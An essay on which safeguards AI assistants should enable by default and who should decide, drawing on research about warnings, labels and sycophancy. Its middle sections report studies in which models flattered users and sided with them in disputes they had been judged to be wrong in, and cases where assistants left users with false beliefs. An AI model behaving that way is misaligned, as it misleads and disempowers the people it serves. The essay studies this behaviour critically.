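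A more accurate model is both a safeguard and a better product, so companies have commercial reasons to provide it. But its remaining errors are unmarked, and someone who has grown used to correct answers may be less likely to question any that are still wrong.

Stating uncertainty inside the answer is a possible remedy. In Warren's experiment, one version of the plant advice warned that few sources gave the same instructions and suggested checking elsewhere. Signs of confidence in the text and labels beneath it did not clearly differ in their effect on perceived accuracy. Warren and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people's reactions to stated doubt depend heavily on its wording.

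### Side effects

People heed warnings less when they see too many of them. Doctors have had this problem for decades, because prescribing software warns them about possible drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. At that rate, they would be about a quarter as likely to accept a reminder in a visit with five as in a visit with one.

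Ignoring warnings can be sensible if most are false alarms. When a share *p* of an assistant's answers is wrong, and a detector flags a share *s* of the wrong answers and *f* of the right ones, the proportion of flagged answers that really are wrong is

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If a detector flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and 10% of all answers are wrong, half of its warnings are correct. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, about one warning in 12 is correct, although the detector is as good as before. Warnings therefore have to become more selective as models improve, or users will learn to dismiss them.

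Labelling some items can also change how people see the unlabelled ones. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*, because readers may assume that an unlabelled story has passed a check. In one of their experiments, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of the false headlines as false, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the unlabelled false headlines.

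Whether such labels help overall depends on how many false stories they cover. Each labelled story lowers sharing by 13.7 points and each unlabelled one raises it by 6.4, so the two effects balance when fact-checkers label

6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4) ≈ 32%

of false stories. Below that, the labels would increase the sharing of false news. The real threshold is probably lower, since readers who rarely see a label have less reason to read anything into its absence. Marking true stories as well seems to solve the problem. When the researchers did so, people would have shared 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly fewer than with no labels at all. For an AI assistant, this suggests that marking a few doubtful sentences could make the rest look verified unless the assistant also shows which ones it has checked.

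Safeguards can also make people doubt true claims. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Similarly, Warren and colleagues found that signs of low confidence in a chatbot's answers lowered the perceived accuracy of correct and wrong answers by about the same amount. They also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. As with cognitive forcing, this problem grows as the AI becomes more accurate.

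Finally, a default safeguard can drive people away. The reported fall in ChatGPT's daily users may be an example, and fact-checks put some very liberal voters off the MSNBC newsletter. The harm depends on where people go. Suppose an assistant's users get 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, a safeguard reduces this to 19, and anyone who leaves moves to a rival with 25. The safeguard then increases total errors if more than one user in six leaves. If it reduced errors to 15, it would increase the total only if more than half left. A default that prevents few errors can therefore do net harm even if only a small share of users leave, but an easy off switch may keep some of them from leaving.

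## Which safeguards should be on by default, and who should decide?

A default that prevents many errors can still be a bad idea if it wastes the time of people who would have avoided them anyway. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed a standard they called asymmetric paternalism, under which a policy should greatly help people who make mistakes while burdening everyone else little or not at all. The usual example is automatic enrolment in a pension, which leaves people with savings if they would never have got round to joining and lets anyone who doesn't want a pension leave.

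Camerer and his co-authors put the condition as a formula:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I* + ΔΠ > 0

Here *p* is the share of people who would make the mistake, *B* the benefit to each of them, *C* the loss to each of the others, *I* the cost of running the policy and ΔΠ the change in companies' profits. For simplicity, we leave out the last two. If 5% of people would make the mistake, the policy is worthwhile when each of them gains more than 19 times what each other person loses. A safeguard that saves them ten minutes could take up to about 30 seconds of everyone else's time. If only 1% would make the mistake, the limit falls to about six seconds. As AI models become more accurate and fewer people would make the mistake, a safeguard therefore has to take less of everyone else's time.

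### A test with five parts

For AI assistants, the standard can be turned into five questions:

1. Can users see their own need? If they can, as with online abuse, an opt-in setting may be enough.
2. How much does the safeguard help the people who need it? The measure is errors prevented, not clicks or satisfaction.
3. What does it cost people who gain little? Costs include time, clutter and correct answers that users reject because of a warning.
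4. How serious is the error? A wrong drug dose justifies more interruption than a wrong release date for a film.
5. How easily can people switch the safeguard off, and does their choice last? The court case about Meta's feed setting turned largely on whether it did.

A good answer to one question can make up for a poor answer to another. A safeguard with almost no downsides doesn't need to prevent many errors, but one that people can't switch off needs good answers to all the other questions.

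The answer to the third question is the easiest to underestimate, because small delays add up. The ten-second wait from the earlier example adds 1,000 seconds per 100 answers. If it prevents two errors, it is worthwhile only when avoiding each error is worth more than 500 seconds, or over eight minutes. If the wait applied only to the riskiest tenth of answers and still prevented both errors, it would add 100 seconds, and the threshold would fall to 50 seconds per error.

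The average of two errors prevented per 100 answers might combine very different users. Suppose the pause prevents 0.5 errors per 100 answers for a careful user and 3.5 for an error-prone one, and each error would waste ten minutes. The table shows how much time each user gains or loses overall.

| | Pause on all 100 answers | Pause on the riskiest 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful user | Loses 700 seconds | Gains 200 seconds |
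| Error-prone user | Gains 1,100 seconds | Gains 2,000 seconds |

The universal pause slows careful users to benefit error-prone ones. The selective pause helps both groups, so it meets the standard of asymmetric paternalism without anyone having to work out which users are error-prone.

This depends on whether the assistant can identify risky answers. If the riskiest tenth contained only one of the two errors, preventing that error would take 100 seconds of pauses. Pausing on the other 90 answers too would prevent the second error but take another 900 seconds, which is worthwhile only if the error would waste more than 15 minutes.

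### Eight verdicts

The next table applies the first three questions to eight safeguards. Seriousness depends more on what the user is asking than on the safeguard, and the off switch is up to the designer, so both factor into the verdicts.

| Safeguard | Can users see the need? | Gain for those who need it | Cost to the others | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Rarely | Small so far | Small | On where the doubt is real |
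| Resistance to sycophancy | Rarely | Moderate in personal advice | Small | On |
| Extra reasoning | Sometimes | Large on some questions | Delay | On for hard questions |
| Visible source passages | Sometimes | Unclear | Very small | On |
| Think-first prompts | Rarely | Moderate if the AI is often wrong | Large if frequent | Off, except for risky decisions |
| Guided-question tutoring | Rarely | Large for students | Large for people who just want an answer | On in schools, off elsewhere |
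| Opposing views | Rarely | Unknown | Moderate | On for contested questions |
| Debiasing training | Rarely | Moderate | Large | Opt-in for adults, taught in schools |

Chatbots should state their uncertainty by default, in a sentence about what is doubtful and why rather than a score on every answer. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of AI users said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and games. Their experiment also slightly supports using a sentence. People who saw source icons together with a sentence about confidence rated the chatbot 3.50 out of 5 for providing enough information to judge the answer, compared with 3.34 among those who saw a separate confidence bubble. The weakest point of this safeguard is calibration, meaning how well stated doubt matches the actual chance of error.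 Warren and colleagues favour cautious indicators because a confident mistake damages trust more than a hesitant correct answer does. But a company that takes this advice too far will hedge everything, and users will then learn nothing from the hedges.

Resistance to sycophancy should also be on by default, and of all the safeguards it has the strongest case for being made hard to turn off. An assistant that flatters its users gives them no reason to look for the setting that would stop it. The strongest objection is that many people like the flattery, and some may need a version of it.

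Extra reasoning should switch on automatically for hard questions, with a button to skip it, because very few free ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model when they had to select it themselves. The main weakness of this default is that users may not trust the system that decides which questions are hard, since they can't tell whether they got a fast answer because the question was easy or because the company was saving money.

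Source passages barely inconvenience people who ignore them, so even a modest benefit would justify showing them. They should be quotations attached to particular claims, and they should open within the chat. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this to bare links because it took less effort and let them see exactly what came from the source. The main weakness is that a source can reassure people who never read it. One interviewee said a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. A passage can also mislead people who do read it, if the assistant ends the quotation just before the writer withdraws the claim.

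Think-first prompts fail the test as a general default. They reduced overreliance when a simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time, but prompting on every question would waste a lot of time with an assistant that is usually right. The prompts make more sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending money or changing a medication. The main weakness of this verdict is that a question can seem ordinary even when a wrong answer could do serious harm. For example, the answer to "How much water should my grandmother drink?" could be dangerous if she has heart failure.

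Guided-question tutoring should be on by default in school accounts. Teachers should control the setting, because the safeguard is meant for students who are impatient for the answer. In the Turkish trial, guardrails largely prevented the harm that plain GPT-4 did to exam results, but they only brought students level with classmates who had no AI. The main weakness of a school default is that students can open another assistant in a new tab. Outside school accounts, tutoring should stay opt-in, because an adult who needs a spreadsheet formula usually hasn't asked for a lesson.

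Answers should include opposing views by default when informed people disagree, as they do about whether to ban handguns, but not on questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, where a second side would misinform people. Political bias seems to be about equally strong at different levels of numeracy, so any benefit should be widely spread. It is unclear whether there is much benefit, because when students in Taber and Lodge's study read arguments from both sides, the more knowledgeable ones rated the arguments they disagreed with as weak. The main weakness of this recommendation is that somebody has to decide which questions are contested.

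Debiasing training requires people to take part, so it can't simply be turned on for them. Schools can put it in the timetable, and the classes in Bihar had lasting benefits. For adults it has to remain optional, and its main weakness is that the people with the most to learn may never enrol.

### Users like being agreed with

Of these safeguards, resistance to sycophancy is the hardest to leave to users or competition. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

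After the live conversations, people whose AI had agreed with them rated themselves 25% more in the right than people whose AI had disagreed. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet in both experiments, people rated the agreeable AI's replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. People used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the AI that agreed as for the one that disagreed.

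The live experiment compared a flattering AI with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the results show the difference between an ally and a critic, not between flattery and a balanced answer. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so nobody knows how many participants were right to feel vindicated. A 13% preference for an ally over a harsh critic isn't enormous, and a company that replaced flattery with balanced advice might well lose fewer users than that figure suggests.

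The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with 801 people, half of whom believed the reply came from a human. An agreeing reply affected both halves about equally, so telling people they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to protect them. Seeing the adviser as objective made the effect stronger, which is a reason for companies to be careful about advertising an assistant as impartial.

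The same article reports that 11 AI models took the user's side in 51% of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the user wrong. The researchers tested models available by the summer of 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to how current assistants behave. But users prefer answers that agree with them, and a new model won't change that.

Anthropic has similar evidence from outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which the AI could leave users with false beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of the first kind were the most common, but they occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

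Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's judgment or sent messages it had written. Those users often said they regretted it. People seem to give a harmful answer a lower rating once they notice the harm, and a false belief is the kind of harm they are least likely to notice. The ratings were voluntary and applied to whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

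User choice is a weak remedy for sycophancy, because the people who enjoy agreement most have the least reason to change the setting. Competition is also a weak remedy, because a company can lose users to a more flattering rival even if its own answers are better for them. Training on user approval could reinforce the problem, and the usual correction isn't reliable. Anthropic's researchers tested a standard preference model, which scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones, on 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such deference much.

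A strict default could still hurt some people. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirmation from ChatGPT, and they argue against eliminating agreeable behaviour entirely. Others in the same discussions warned that isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on it. Separating tone from judgment may help with both concerns. In the experiment with imagined disputes, a warm, informal style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but taking their side did. An assistant could let users choose how warm it is, but not let them switch off its disagreement. This wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, but it would provide much of what people mean by support.

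### Objections to deciding for other people

Many people will object that adults should be free to think badly if they want to. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein argues that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, since they might know best how to live their own lives, but that strong evidence of harm can sometimes justify a ban. He lists others who go further and defend coercion: Sarah Conly, Ryan Bubb, Richard Pildes, and apparently George Loewenstein, one of Camerer's co-authors on the much milder 2003 proposal.

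The usual reply, that some default is unavoidable, holds for safeguards that change the answer. An assistant has to express some degree of confidence and respond somehow to a bad business plan, and praising the plan influences the user as much as criticising it. The reply doesn't hold for pauses and quizzes, which an assistant can do without, so they need a stronger justification and an easy off switch.

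A safeguard can also replace the judgment it was meant to protect. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. A default against sycophancy should therefore make an assistant point out a missing fact or how the other person in a dispute probably sees it, but not declare who was wrong. The article makes an exception for acute crises, when immediate safety should come first.

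People may also lose skills if software does their checking for them. Not every lost skill matters, and *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It counts a loss as disempowering when the skill is necessary for seeing the world accurately, or for judging and acting according to one's own values. Forgetting how to do long division is probably a small loss, but someone who can no longer tell a good source from a bad one depends on whoever runs the assistant. That is a reason to show people the evidence for important claims even when the assistant has already checked them.

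Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) object more generally that policymakers are too quick to use nudges when they could teach people to decide well. They call interventions that do this boosts. A default stops working when somebody removes it, but a boost improves a skill, so its effect should last. A boost also has to be transparent and needs the person's cooperation, so people can decline it.

Converting percentages into whole numbers is a good example of a boost. The detector described earlier flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When 1% of answers are wrong, it flags 9 of the 10 wrong answers in every 1,000 and 99 of the 990 right ones. These counts make it easy to see that only 9 of its 108 warnings are correct. Anyone who learns this method can also use it on medical tests, without any software.

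Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, review many other boosts. One is lateral reading, which means looking up what others say about a source instead of studying the page itself, as professional fact-checkers do. Some boosts seem to help the worse-off. For instance, short training in self-regulation at school can reduce the enrolment gap between richer and poorer pupils. But Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts require effort and motivation, and so can create or worsen inequality. They also warn against making individuals responsible for problems that companies or governments should fix.

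A safeguard can be both a boost and a default. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff count some changes to how information is presented as boosts, even if they improve decisions only in one setting. By that definition, an assistant that by default adds percentages to a table of raw counts is giving a boost. Some defaults may also teach, as the explanations without recommendations that Gajos and Mamykina tested did. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's criterion suggests testing for this by removing the safeguard and checking whether people still make fewer errors.

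Teaching also can't replace defaults for people who need help today. Suppose a two-hour course prevents two errors in every 100 questions, and a person asks 100 questions a month. Not counting the time spent applying the skill, that is an hour of course time per error avoided after one month, five minutes after a year, and 50 seconds after six years, the same as the selective pause. The course is still worth taking, particularly because the skill also applies to newspapers and salespeople, but a 14-year-old has much more time to benefit from it than someone with one urgent question.

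The hardest objection to answer is about who decides what counts as bias. Neumann and colleagues describe how quickly a company can change its position. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction telling its chatbot Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar instruction, and on 15 July it told Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of xAI or its founder, Elon Musk. Each edit changed what counted as a fair answer for everyone who used that version of Grok, and none required retraining the model.

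Being able to change defaults quickly can be useful. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT's system prompt to quickly reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy. But a company could add a bias just as quickly. The best available protection is probably to limit defaults on contested questions to how the assistant presents them. It can say which facts are in dispute, present the strongest case for each side and give its sources without telling people what to conclude. The company would still decide which questions are contested, so it should publish its rules and record every change to them.

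### Asking, personalising and triggering

A company could avoid choosing a default by making each user choose at setup. Users would then know the tool exists, even if they declined it. But they would have to predict whether they need it before they had received any wrong answers. Most people overestimate their own judgment, and those who rate their AI skills highly aren't necessarily more skilled.

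A required choice might work better for sycophancy than for most things. Few people would tick a box asking for flattery, even though many reward it when they get it. If someone asks for candid feedback at setup, while thinking about what they want from an assistant, that choice can protect them later when they would rather hear praise. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging, and one of their examples is changing your own notification settings. No experiment described here has tested it with sycophancy, and a user annoyed by honest feedback could still change the setting.

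Personalised defaults would give each person the safeguards that suit them. Buçinca's experiments on exercise advice suggest that this can improve decisions, although the program used in them had information about when the AI was wrong. A real product that learned from thumbs-up ratings would give more agreement to people who enjoy it, which would remove the safeguard from those who need it most. Learning from users' mistakes would work better, but the company would then hold a record of each person's weaknesses, which would be valuable to an unscrupulous advertiser.

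Triggered safeguards appear only when a question or answer looks risky. They don't require classifying people, and the calculation for the pause shows how much time they can save. Detecting errors is difficult, but an assistant can usually recognise a question about medication, contracts or investments, which are also subjects where most people told Warren and colleagues they wanted to know about an AI's doubts. Topic-based triggers will still miss the question about the grandmother's water. Assistants should therefore use them to decide when to interrupt people, but keep safeguards that take users little time or effort, such as source passages and honest wording, on everywhere.

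### What companies and lawmakers already require

Leading developers have already written several of these defaults into their public rules. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs its models not to flatter users, to express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision, and to take an objective point of view unless asked otherwise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also rules out flattery and calls for calibrated confidence. It permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for code doesn't have to be taught how to write it. This is similar to the distinction between making tutoring the default in schools and making it the default everywhere.

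These documents are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them. A published rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of how well their system prompts work, and most keep the prompts secret. There are good reasons for some secrecy, such as making safety rules harder to get around, but the users Neumann and colleagues surveyed wanted to see the prompts.

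The law requires much less. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, though ordinary flattery probably wouldn't qualify. For high-risk uses such as hiring, it will require that systems be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much. That duty doesn't apply yet, and it won't cover most everyday conversations with an assistant.

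California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. A separate state law on AI-generated content covers images, video and audio but not text.

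Of these safeguards, the EU and California both most clearly require telling users that they are talking to a machine. This disclosure is easy to implement and enforce, and people have other good reasons to want it. But in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, believing that a reply came from an AI did not detectably protect people from flattery. Neither the EU nor California appears to require general-purpose assistants to state their uncertainty, quote their sources or resist agreeing with users.

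Not all of these safeguards should be required by law. A legal duty to state uncertainty would encourage companies to put a disclaimer on every answer, because that is the safest way to comply. Companies already have a reason to provide safeguards that users want and can see working, such as source passages. Outside pressure is more useful where companies gain from leaving a safeguard out. Cheng and colleagues make this argument about sycophancy and call for regulation or another form of external accountability.

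A workable rule could require tests instead of particular wording. An auditor could ask an assistant the same factual question many times while hinting at different preferred answers, and publish how often the answer changes. For personal disputes, the auditor could describe the same conflict from each person's side. The assistant would fail if it told both people they were right, and the auditor wouldn't have to decide who was. These tests wouldn't catch an assistant that is consistently wrong, and a company could train its model to pass them. But they would give users information they can't get from their own conversations, where they see only the response to their own side.
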